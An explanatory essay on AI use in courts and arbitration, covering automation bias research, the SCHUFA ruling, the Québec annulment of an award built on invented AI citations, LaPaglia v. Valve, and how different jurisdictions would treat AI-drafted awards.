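Courts have mostly used this kind of software for large numbers of similar cases. Germany's Stuttgart Higher Regional Court received thousands of appeals from car owners over diesel emissions, many nearly identical. It worked with IBM on OLGA, a program that sorts the appeals by features such as the engine type and the lower court's ruling, so judges can deal with matching cases together. The local court in Frankfurt tested a related program, FRAUKE, on passengers' claims over delayed flights. FRAUKE extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay, and helps judges assemble a judgment from passages the court has used before.

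Both German programs leave the software little to decide. The judges wrote the standard passages, and each case requires choosing which one fits. The main danger is that the program will miss an unusual fact in a case.

Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the island's courts, went further in 2023 and presented a generative AI system that drafts judgments in two common kinds of criminal case, drink-driving and helping fraudsters (for instance, by lending them a bank account). The Judicial Yuan said the drafts were for reference and that judges remained responsible. Lawyers still objected, because a criminal judgment has to weigh the particular defendant's circumstances, while a draft based on past judgments starts from those of a typical defendant.

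Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a tool called MARIA in December 2024. It drafts reports on a case's history and summaries of judgments. The country's rules on AI in courts treat these tasks as lower-risk than evaluating evidence.

China has used AI in its courts on a larger scale than any other country. In 2024 the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court began using a system, based on a large language model, that assists judges from the filing of a case to the drafting of the judgment. A December 2022 opinion of the Supreme People's Court provides that AI may not replace a judge, however far the technology advances. Under the opinion, AI results are for reference only, and users may stop using AI at any time.

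Some Chinese software influences judges without drafting anything. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman and colleagues, 2021) describes systems that compare a judge's proposed ruling with past rulings and flag it if it differs too much from them. These warnings can catch careless or corrupt decisions, but they also discourage judges from disagreeing with the software, particularly where supervisors can see them. Judges may have to explain a ruling that departs from the software's prediction but not one that follows it, which gives them a good reason not to use their power to disagree.

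### What people do with a machine's answer

Anchoring is the tendency to be swayed by the first number or answer one sees, and judges are subject to it too. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports tests of 167 American magistrate judges. In one exercise, the judges chose damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Some also read that the defendant had asked for dismissal, claiming the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that kind of federal case. The request was hopeless, and nearly all the judges rejected it. Yet those who had read it awarded $882,000 on average, against $1,249,000 for the others.

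*Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) found that a prosecutor's demand influenced sentences even when it appeared random. German legal professionals read about a shoplifting case and rolled dice, which the researchers had loaded, to determine the demand. Those who rolled three months chose an average sentence of about five months, and those who rolled nine chose nearly eight. The study was small, and its procedure was unlike real sentencing. Still, an AI draft should influence a reviewer more than dice do, because it gives reasons and is often right. Because following the draft is often sensible, agreement alone does not show that a reviewer has failed.

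The better test of human review is how reviewers perform when the AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 45% even among the most experienced.

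Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent test with a large language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave six cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Half received accurate advice from the model, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Although the physicians were free to ignore the advice, those given the errors scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with about 85% for the others. The experiment is small, but it bears directly on the AAA's reliance on trained reviewers.

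Evidence from legal work supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025), 127 law students completed legal tasks with a reasoning model, a specialist legal tool, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. Some of the reasoning model's fabrications remained in what the students handed in, so their checks had missed them. The specialist tool, which searches legal databases, added almost no fabrications. A practising arbitrator with a reputation to protect may check more carefully than students working on assignments.

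An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, provides evidence on the other side. Researchers randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk-scoring system's output at a defendant's first hearing. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the system's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge also did better than the system would have done alone, so the judge's independence served the defendants well. But a judge can easily set aside a score, while an arbitrator who sets aside a complete draft award must write another in less than a week, for a share of a $2,500 fee.

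*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when the human was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This suggests that judges and arbitrators can use AI more safely to help with writing than to reach conclusions.

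Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which reviews 41 such policies. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep discretion to override the algorithm, and some demand that human input be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, because they rely too much on algorithms and often make poor choices when they override them. He says the policies then cause harm by making a faulty system look acceptable and by shifting blame onto the person who signed.

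Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency should justify using one at all and show with evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine and approve the plan. For the AAA, this would mean testing its arbitrators on drafts with known errors and publishing how many they catch.

The AAA offered weaker evidence when it told Feiner that a human arbitrator is about as likely to disagree with the AI's decision as with another human arbitrator's. This is encouraging if the arbitrators decided the cases before seeing the AI's answer, but if they saw it first, anchoring could explain the result.

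### The SCHUFA ruling

European data protection law has a test for when human involvement is too slight to count. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can seem to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer proposes.

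The Court of Justice of the European Union considered such an arrangement in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA reported a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but the agency refused to disclose the details, calling them a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that the lender made the decisions and it made none.

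The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, applicants could not get an explanation from SCHUFA and the lender would not have one.

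Under the ruling, the test is how much the machine's output determines the result in practice, even if a person formally has the last word. This partly answers Green's complaint that rules against "solely" automated decisions are easy to escape. An Amsterdam appeals court had taken a similar approach earlier in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff reviewed such cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

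Applied to adjudication, the test would measure how strongly arbitrators draw on the software's draft. An outsider could begin with how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome. But a rate near zero might mean that arbitrators approve everything, or that the drafts are good and any competent arbitrator would agree. Only a comparison with decisions that arbitrators reach without a draft can distinguish these explanations.

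The ruling has limited direct reach because the GDPR protects individuals, so a construction company cannot rely on Article 22, and because most AAA cases have no connection with Europe. Article 22 also has exceptions, including one for explicit consent, which an opt-in system could try to use. Even then, the person keeps the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An institution that offered an AI arbitrator for consumer or employment disputes in Europe would have to take the ruling and these rights into account.

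### Ways to keep review real

The measure against over-reliance with the best support is making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared ways of presenting AI advice to 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that forced people to think first, for example by asking for their own choice before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the advice did. People also liked these designs less, which may be why products seldom include them.

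Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. So recording a reading first protects the reviewer's independence but does not guarantee better answers. An arbitrator needs that independence because the non-delegation rule is about who decides, although the parties may care more about accuracy. The extra step did not lengthen the radiologists' task, but reading a construction file takes much longer than looking at an X-ray.

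The AAA could add this step by including one more screen before the software's analysis. After reading the filings, the arbitrator would use it to write a few sentences on who should win each issue. The note would also be good evidence if a losing party later alleged that the software had decided the case, just as the arbitrators' account of their preliminary view was good evidence in *P v Q*.

Another measure is to show the reviewer the case for both outcomes. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggestion had less effect on experts prompted to think of arguments against it. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested a version with AI in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. People answering questions about a story they could not read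 were right 88% of the time when two AI models argued for opposite answers, against 60% with no help. They also did better than people who heard from only one AI adviser.

For the steel contract, the software would draft two awards, one for the buyer and one for the supplier, each as strong as the filings allow. The arbitrator would then have to choose, because there would be no default to approve. Two drafts are also more likely to include an argument that a single draft would leave out. But a model can make a weak case sound respectable, so two fluent drafts may make an easy dispute look close.

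Warnings are the most common measure and have the least evidence behind them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing if it came with written cautions about its limits. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested those cautions on 878 lay people with jury experience, who judged 50 past cases. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk of reoffending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is probably useful, but the physicians in Pakistan showed automation bias even after 20 hours of training.

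A log of every change the arbitrator makes to a draft would help a court investigate a particular award. Whether it also makes the arbitrator more careful depends on whether anybody reads it. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a flight simulator made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they had to answer for other parts of the task. An arbitrator whose edits stay confidential answers to nobody for them. If the AAA only counted edits, arbitrators could raise the count by rewording sentences.

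As drafting software improves, reviewers will find its remaining errors harder to catch, because people often miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. An arbitrator who has approved 99 sound drafts is likewise looking for a rare error.

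Airports test whether screeners are paying attention by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray stream and recording whether they notice. An arbitral institution could test its reviewers in a similar way, by giving them AI drafts from closed cases with a decisive argument left out or the conclusion reversed, and could remove reviewers who regularly sign them. It should not do this in live cases, where a missed error would harm a real party. The test would directly measure how often reviewers catch serious errors in AI drafts. With 17 arbitrators, the AAA's pool is still small enough to test everyone in it.

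## When courts set aside awards made with AI

An arbitral institution can test its reviewers with faulty drafts, but a losing party sees only the signed award. To have it set aside, that party must persuade a court that one of a short list of grounds applies. In April 2026 a Québec judge annulled an award because the arbitrator had relied on AI, apparently the first such ruling anywhere, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*. An American challenge had failed four months earlier for a reason unrelated to AI. In both cases the losing party could point to oddities in the award but could not see how the arbitrator had reached the decision.

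### The Québec award

*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec Superior Court case, arose from a claim for about CAD 1,225,000 in back pay. Centre de Santé Osman runs a residence for adults on behalf of the public health service in Montréal. In 2021 it asked for payment for a period when, it said, it had places ready but received nothing for them. The health authority gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the residences' association, then gave Osman or ARIHQ 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement. ARIHQ sent one on 1 August 2024, nearly three years after the refusal.

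The parties chose the lawyer Michel Jeanniot as sole arbitrator from the agreement's list of ten names. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim on 8 August because the notice was late, so he never decided whether the authority owed Osman anything. Osman and ARIHQ applied to annul the award on 5 and 6 November, just inside the strict three-month limit.

They argued first that the award was contrary to public policy. Québec's Civil Code forbids contracts that change the legal time limit for suing, which is three years for a breach of contract. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because an arbitrator's mistake of law does not justify annulment, even when the law is mandatory. A court may ask only whether the result conflicts with fundamental principles. Sheehan added that a duty to give notice is not a time limit for suing. In 2012 Québec's Court of Appeal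 had enforced a 120-day notice clause against a building contractor, reasoning that the right to sue does not arise until the contractor gives notice. Real precedent supported Jeanniot's result, although Jeanniot had not cited it.

### How the judge got from fake sources to delegation

The applicants also argued that the arbitration had not followed the agreed procedure, which is a ground for annulment in Québec. The health authority replied that the use of AI is not on the statutory list of grounds. Sheehan agreed, but held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that arbitrator. He relied on the parties' freedom to choose, the secrecy of deliberations, public confidence in arbitration and the value of writing reasons. On the last point, he quoted an observation from an earlier appeal ruling that adjudicators often discover a first impression is wrong when they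 try to justify it in writing.

Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators, but he wrote that the chosen arbitrator should draft the decision without delegating it to third parties. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Dutch ruling that let the Yukos awards stand even though an assistant may have written most of the key chapters.

Jeanniot's own legal analysis cited five sources: an article, three court decisions and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article, and its supposed author's name was misspelt in Jeanniot's award. The reference numbers of the three court decisions led to unrelated rulings. SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that the cited arbitral award did not exist. A real decision has a similar reference number, but it applied a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, whereas Jeanniot had cited his source for a 30-day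 limit in a contract. Jeanniot mentioned other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

The health authority argued that without an expert the court should not conclude that the sources were fictitious or that AI was involved. Sheehan replied that the applicants only had to show that their account was more likely than not, and that looking up the reference numbers had settled whether the decisions existed. A challenge is much cheaper when it doesn't need an expert. Russia hired two linguists to work out who had written the Yukos awards, while Osman's lawyers needed a legal database and a letter from a publisher.

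In a few lines, Sheehan found it more likely than not that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, had delegated his power to decide and abdicated his role of reviewing the result, because every source behind his reasoning was invented. The authority had cited federal cases in which immigration officers used a program called Chinook and the courts upheld their decisions. Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence showed that an officer had decided, and because Chinook displays application data and contains no AI.

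The judgment also lists five risks of using AI in legal decisions:

- It can invent sources that look genuine.
- It lacks the discretion and human values that some decisions need.
- It can reproduce bias, and its makers are unwilling to disclose how it works.
- It may reveal confidential information, which for an adjudicator can breach the secrecy of deliberations.
- The public may lose trust in the courts if people believe that a machine decided.

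Only the invented sources affected the outcome. Some of the other points are doubtful. Sheehan wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result. That is a poor description of a language model, and his own account of bias describes AI as statistical. Whether a provider keeps or reuses what an arbitrator types depends on the service and the contract.

Under Sheehan's ruling, an award should not be set aside merely because it contains wrong references or because the arbitrator drafted it with AI. Where the use of AI is minimal or concerns a minor issue, a court should weigh the nature of the breach, the damage to the integrity of the proceedings and the effect on the award. He left open what should happen on an appeal or in a judicial review of a public decision, where a court might uphold a correct or reasonable decision despite the breach. In this case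 he thought the breach was serious, because a party could reasonably believe that checking the sources would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

Commentary on the case, including Arbitration Matters' *Québec*, mentions no appeal. A trial judge made the ruling, and it does not bind courts elsewhere, but it applies a ground for setting aside awards that many countries share.

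### Did the fake citations prove delegation?

Jeanniot has given a different account. According to *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown, he told the trade journal Global Arbitration Review that he had assessed the facts and the contract and drafted the award himself. He said he then asked a legal AI tool for further authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted not checking them and said he had trusted the service in good faith. The judgment refers to no evidence from him, so it seems nobody tested this account in court.

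Fake citations do little to settle which version is true. The odds that AI made the decision, once the fakes come to light, are:

odds beforehand × P(fake sources | AI decided) ÷ P(fake sources | arbitrator decided and AI added sources)

An AI tool may be about as likely to invent sources when it adds references as when it writes the whole award. If so, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the fraction is close to 1 and the fakes barely change the odds. The fakes are strong evidence that Jeanniot used AI and that nobody checked its output, but much weaker evidence about who decided the case.

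Other features of the award count against Jeanniot. He cited no real source of his own. An arbitrator who had researched the law before deciding would probably have found at least one genuine case, such as the 2012 ruling on building contracts. The inventions also extend beyond the footnotes, since several paragraphs explain what Québec's courts had supposedly decided in the non-existent cases, and one quotes the non-existent article. In his favour, an earlier part of the award argues from freedom of contract without citing anything, as one would expect if he reasoned first, though a language model could have written that passage too.

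Sheehan did not need to choose between the two versions to find fault with the award. Even by Jeanniot's own account, he signed reasons that he had not checked. Jeanniot might say that he exercised the "personal and independent judgment" that the English court required in *P v Q*, but not the reasonable diligence that it also expected. He would plainly fail the test in the Yukos appeal, where the judges asked whether the arbitrators had checked the drafts. Sheehan would have had firmer evidence for finding that Jeanniot failed to review his reasons than for finding that software had decided for him.

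It is also debatable whether Jeanniot's invented cases changed the result. They upheld forfeiture clauses, under which a party loses a right by missing a deadline set in the contract. Sheehan thought it settled that a forfeiture period must come from legislation, so proper checking would have undermined Jeanniot's theory. It might then have led him to the real cases on notice and back to the same result. However, the judgment mentions another arbitrator who decided the same question the other way. Osman has won a second hearing, but the new arbitrator could decide either way and might not award any money.

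### *LaPaglia v. Valve*

The American case began in arbitration before the AAA. John LaPaglia, a customer of Valve's online games shop, Steam, claimed that Valve had used an illegal monopoly to raise prices there. He also wanted compensation for a defective game. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claims with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024. The parties filed their last briefs on 23 December, and Saydah issued a 29-page award for Valve on 7 January 2025.

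In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Morrow (2025), asked a federal court in California to cancel the award on three grounds. The petition alleged that Saydah had combined the customers' claims although the contract prohibited this, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI.

The evidence for that was circumstantial. During a break, Saydah had told the lawyers that he had used ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club. He had also said that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and he issued the award on the day he was due to leave. It contained statements that, according to the petition, nobody had made in evidence, including one about a partnership between Sony and Microsoft and another about horror content on the games platform Roblox. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether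 a person or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy and overgeneralisation suggested AI.

ChatGPT's opinion is almost worthless as proof, because a chatbot has no record of who wrote a passage and the faults it listed are common in hurried human writing. The other clues are weak too. Fifteen days is a short time for a 2,000-page transcript, but an arbitrator can start drafting during the hearing. The petition called Roblox a children's game with no horror elements, but Roblox users do make horror games, so Saydah's sentence may have been true.

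The statements from outside the record could have supported a better argument. If Saydah relied on a market fact that neither side had raised, LaPaglia lost the chance to answer it, whether a person or AI wrote the sentence. The petition used these statements mainly as clues that AI had written the award, so the case depended on the point that was hardest to prove.

Valve replied that there was no evidence beyond the chatbot's opinion. It also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyers in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had fabricated. The petition attributed a quotation about delegation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, a post on a legal blog, the quotation seems to come from an editor's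 note in an old volume of case reports, which a legal AI company reproduces on its website.

Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, had called the case the first direct judicial test of whether AI drafting can undermine an award. Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding that question, because the amount in dispute did not exceed the $75,000 threshold for federal cases between citizens of different states. The Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself give federal courts power to hear such petitions. Consumers with small claims will often face the same obstacle and have to go to a state court.

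If other courts have since ruled on a similar challenge, their rulings have drawn little notice. Courts in some countries hear arbitration cases in private, so a few rulings may be confidential.

### What a challenger must show

Most countries allow similar complaints about an award but differ on how much the error must have mattered. The UNCITRAL Model Law is a United Nations template that many countries have copied, and both Germany and Québec drew on it. The New York Convention governs the enforcement of awards abroad.

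| Law | Grounds that could cover AI | Threshold | Must the error have affected the result? | How a party loses the right to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Federal Arbitration Act, section 10 | Arbitrator exceeded their powers, refused to hear material evidence, or otherwise misbehaved | Very high, and ordinary mistakes do not count | General misbehaviour must have prejudiced a party. The Act sets no such condition for excess of powers | Missing the three-month limit, or staying silent about a known problem |
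| England, Arbitration Act, sections 33 and 68 | Serious irregularity, including a breach of the duty to act fairly | High | Yes, it must cause substantial injustice | Missing the 28-day limit, or carrying on without objecting (section 73) |
| Model Law, Article 34 | A party could not present its case, the procedure departed from the agreement, or the award conflicts with public policy | Most courts look for a serious defect | The text does not require it, but courts usually consider it | Missing the three-month limit, or carrying on despite a known breach |
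| France, Article 1520 | Tribunal did not follow its mandate, breached due process, or made an award contrary to international public policy | The breach must fall within a listed ground | The text does not require it, but an undebated point should have mattered to the outcome | Missing the one-month limit (longer for parties abroad), or knowingly failing to object in time |
| Germany, section 1059 | Much as in the Model Law | Much as in the Model Law | For procedural breaches, an effect must be presumable | Missing the three-month limit, or carrying on despite a known breach |
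| New York Convention, Article V | Much as in the Model Law, or a court at the seat has set the award aside | Most courts look for a substantial defect | The text does not require it, but many courts look for a link | The treaty has no express rule, so national courts decide |

American courts do not set aside awards for ordinary mistakes of law or fact, so an award is unlikely to be set aside only because it cites fake cases. Decisions about human arbitrators give challengers more support. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), which Morrow cited, a federal appeals court set aside an award after learning that an arbitrator had lied about being a lawyer. The judges thought it impossible to tell whether the impostor had influenced the other arbitrators. They also allowed the challenge years after the three-month limit because the lie had hidden the problem. A party who discovers hidden AI use late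 could make the same argument. From January 2027, parties in California may also argue that an arbitrator who breaks the new ban on delegating to AI has exceeded their powers, though no court has considered this yet.

Israeli law also treats excess of authority as a ground for cancelling an award. In an August 2026 Globes article, *Can AI "illusions" invalidate an arbitration award?*, an Israeli litigator thought that whether relying on AI amounts to excess of authority could be "no simple legal question".

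In England, the challenger must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. Mayer Brown cites *P v D* (2019), in which the High Court set aside an award resting on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. An arbitrator who adds invented cases after the hearing similarly denies the parties a chance to comment on them. But if real cases support the same conclusion, the award may survive. Section 68 also covers an irregularity that the tribunal admits. An English arbitrator who made Jeanniot's admission would therefore help the losing party prove the irregularity, but not that the tribunal might well have decided differently without it.

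Section 73 matters more when a party rather than the arbitrator introduced the fake case. Under it, a party that takes part without objecting loses the right to complain unless it did not know of the problem and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. Since looking up a citation takes minutes, Mayer Brown warns that lawyers may have to check their opponents' authorities as well as their own. That seems fair, but the rule cannot reasonably apply to fake cases that first appear in the final award.

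The Model Law's drafters left courts free to set aside an award even if the defect was not material, as Wolters Kluwer notes, but in practice courts usually ask how serious the defect was. According to Mondaq, an Ontario court in *Vento v. Mexico* took the approach that an award should generally stand unless the result might reasonably have been different without the breach. Ontario's Court of Appeal later set the same award aside because one arbitrator appeared biased. A defect in who decided the case can therefore be enough to set aside an award without proof that it changed the outcome. Delegating the decision to AI looks more like that kind of defect than a mistake about evidence.

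Under the German provision, a procedural breach justifies setting aside an award only if it "presumably has had an effect" on the award, according to *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. The firm expects the Québec decision to carry weight in Germany because the German and Québec provisions have the same origin. It argues that arbitrators who adopt content without independently assessing the facts and the law have given up their authority to decide.

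French law offers the most direct route to setting aside an award in an international case, because a court can annul an award if the tribunal did not follow its mandate. Mayer Brown thinks this ground would apply if an arbitrator signed an award that AI had decided, and points out that French law allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. A different ground would apply if AI generated decisive material that the parties had no chance to debate.

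Under the New York Convention, a company ordered to pay can wait until the winner tries to enforce the award abroad and object then, even if it missed the deadline for challenging the award at the seat. The enforcing court may hold the delay against it. Osman and LaPaglia could not wait, because they had brought the claims and lost, which left the other side with nothing to enforce. They had to challenge the award itself before the deadline.

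### Three awards in the steel dispute

The steel contract, which capped the supplier's liability except for "wilful default", shows how much these tests diverge. Suppose the arbitrator finds for the buyer and the supplier challenges the award, which the arbitrator could have produced in any of these ways:

- **Invented citations.** The arbitrator reads the file, decides that a deliberate breach is a wilful default, and writes the reasons. An AI tool then supplies four supporting cases, which the arbitrator adds without checking. None exists.
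- **Unread award.** The arbitrator uploads the file to an AI system, which drafts the whole award. Every citation is genuine, the reasons answer both sides and the result is sound. The arbitrator signs without reading the file or the draft.
- **Missing exhibit.** The arbitrator reads an AI summary of the exhibits instead of the exhibits, then decides and writes personally. The summary leaves out a letter in which the buyer agreed to suspend deliveries.

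The table gives likely outcomes if the supplier objects in time and can prove exactly what happened. Apart from the Québec ruling, no court has decided a case like these, so the entries are predictions.

| Law | Invented citations | Unread award | Missing exhibit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably stands | Probably cancelled for excess of powers | Uncertain |
| England | Probably stands if real cases support it | Uncertain | Probably set aside or sent back |
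| Model Law | Depends on how central the cases are | Probably set aside | Probably set aside |
| France | Probably stands unless the cases were decisive | Probably annulled | Uncertain |
| Germany | Depends on whether they presumably affected the award | Probably set aside | Probably set aside |
| New York Convention | Probably enforced | Court may well refuse | Court may well refuse |

The award with invented citations is closest to Jeanniot's own account. Its best defence is that the arbitrator had already reached the conclusion from the contract's wording, so the reasoning would stand without the four cases. A court following Sheehan would ask whether those cases were at the core of the reasoning. If the arbitrator had cited nothing else on the meaning of "wilful default", the supplier could argue, as Osman did, that a search for real authority might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

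Tests based on the result work poorly for the unread award. An English judge would ask whether the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity, but here the tribunal reached no conclusion. If the judge compares the award with what a competent arbitrator would have decided, the supplier loses, because the award is right. If the injustice is that the person the supplier appointed never considered its case, the supplier should win. English courts have taken a similar view of arbitrators who appear biased, since a party before a partial tribunal suffers an injustice whatever the result. The same reasoning should apply to an arbitrator who never decided the case.

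Under German law, the supplier could argue that the use of AI presumably affected the award. Nobody can say what an arbitrator who never formed a view would have decided, as the American judges recognised in the impostor case. A French court would not need to consider that question, because the arbitrator did not carry out the mandate.

The missing exhibit does the most harm, because the letter might have defeated the whole claim. The supplier can argue that the arbitrator never properly heard its main evidence. An American court might answer that the arbitrator admitted the letter and so never "refused" to hear it. A French court might treat the problem as a bad assessment of the evidence, which French courts do not review. In both countries, the supplier can reply that an arbitrator who admits a document without reading it has not heard it. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned the same way about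 officials in *Morgan*.

### What the loser can prove

Outside court, the supplier does not have the information that the table assumes. It has the award, but what it can find there is a poor guide to how much the arbitrator delegated to AI.

The invented citations are the easiest to catch, since anyone can look them up. The missing exhibit is harder to catch. The supplier will notice that the award doesn't mention its letter, but arbitrators need not mention every document, and a judge will probably assume that the arbitrator read the letter and thought it unimportant. The unread award shows no sign of a problem, because its reasons are good, its citations are real and the arbitrator's signature is genuine.

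This problem will grow as AI tools make fewer errors. If a tool gets a proportion *h* of its citations wrong, independently of one another, and nobody checks them, the chance that an award with *n* citations contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With ten citations, that is about 40% at an error rate of 5% and about 5% at an error rate of 0.5%. The arbitrator has delegated just as much in both cases, but the losing party is about eight times less likely to find evidence of it at the lower error rate.

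Courts that look for errors to detect overreliance on AI can catch the wrong arbitrators. An arbitrator who thinks hard about a case but takes references from an unreliable tool may have the award set aside, while the award of one who hands the whole case to a reliable tool stands. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without glaring signs such as hallucinations. Gleiss Lutz expects cases without such signs to be the hardest.

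A judge who sees strong signs of unchecked AI use could get better evidence by inviting the arbitrator to say which tools they used, at what stage, and whether they had already formed a view. In *P v Q* the arbitrators explained in writing how they had worked, whereas Jeanniot gave his account to a journalist after the ruling. The questions need not cover what the arbitrators said to one another. An arbitrator could still lie, but lying to a court is riskier than saying nothing. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a record of how they used AI, so an honest arbitrator would not have to rely on memory alone.

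Mayer Brown suggests that the parties discuss AI with the tribunal at the start of each case, because the technology changes too quickly for them to rely on a clause drafted years earlier. If the parties and the tribunal agree that the arbitrator will read the exhibits, write down a provisional view before using AI, and keep a log, an arbitrator who fails to do so departs from the agreed procedure. The supplier would then have to prove only that the arbitrator broke a specific promise, not that software made the decision, though most courts would still ask whether the breach mattered. The parties should also agree on who may see the log, because otherwise the arbitrator may withhold it as part of the deliberations.

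Sheehan annulled the Québec award because the parties had chosen Jeanniot to decide. Arbitration Matters points out that, by the same reasoning, parties who expressly ask for AI to make some or all of the decision have very little room to complain that it did.

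## Whether parties can agree to an AI arbitrator with no human

Parties who agree to an AI arbitrator may have little ground to object that no human decided their case, but the winner may still need a court to enforce the decision. If the contract calls for an AI arbitrator and no human, nobody has delegated anything, so the non-delegation rule does not directly apply. A court would instead have to decide whether the software's decision counts as an award. Scholars have debated this since at least 2020, when Eidenmueller and Varesis predicted in *What is an Arbitration?* that fully AI-run arbitration would become technically feasible. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

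### The case for consent

*Don't Kill the Baby!* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) makes one of the fullest arguments that parties can consent to an AI arbitrator. Because arbitration is a matter of contract, parties can already give up much of what a court would provide. They can have the arbitrator decide on documents without a hearing. In "baseball" arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's figure or the other's. Commodity traders have long let fellow traders with no legal training settle disputes about quality by inspecting the goods. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1960 that arbitrators need not give reasons. The objections that an AI is not a lawyer and cannot explain its decisions therefore also apply to much human arbitration.

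Broyde and Mei add that if informed adults prefer a machine, outsiders should not forbid it out of concern about bias or lack of empathy. They cite Judge Richard Posner, who wrote in a 1994 case that parties may choose any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three monkeys". Posner was joking, but his exceptions imply that consent has some limit.

The practical argument for AI arbitrators is that they could charge less. The founders of Arbitrus.ai, an AI arbitration service, estimate that an efficient human arbitrator who charges $500 an hour would need 21 hours for a modest case. The fee would be $10,500, or 14% of a $75,000 claim, before legal fees. At that price, a customer with a good $2,000 claim would have no reason to arbitrate. An AI system that charged $50 and upheld 80% of good claims would give the customer an expected gain of 0.8 × $2,000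 − $50 = $1,550, compared with nothing if they didn't pursue the claim.

However, a system that rejects a fifth of good claims will probably also uphold some bad ones, making respondents pay money they don't owe. The bargain is most attractive to parties who could be on either side of a claim, such as two companies that trade with each other regularly.

### How Arbitrus.ai works

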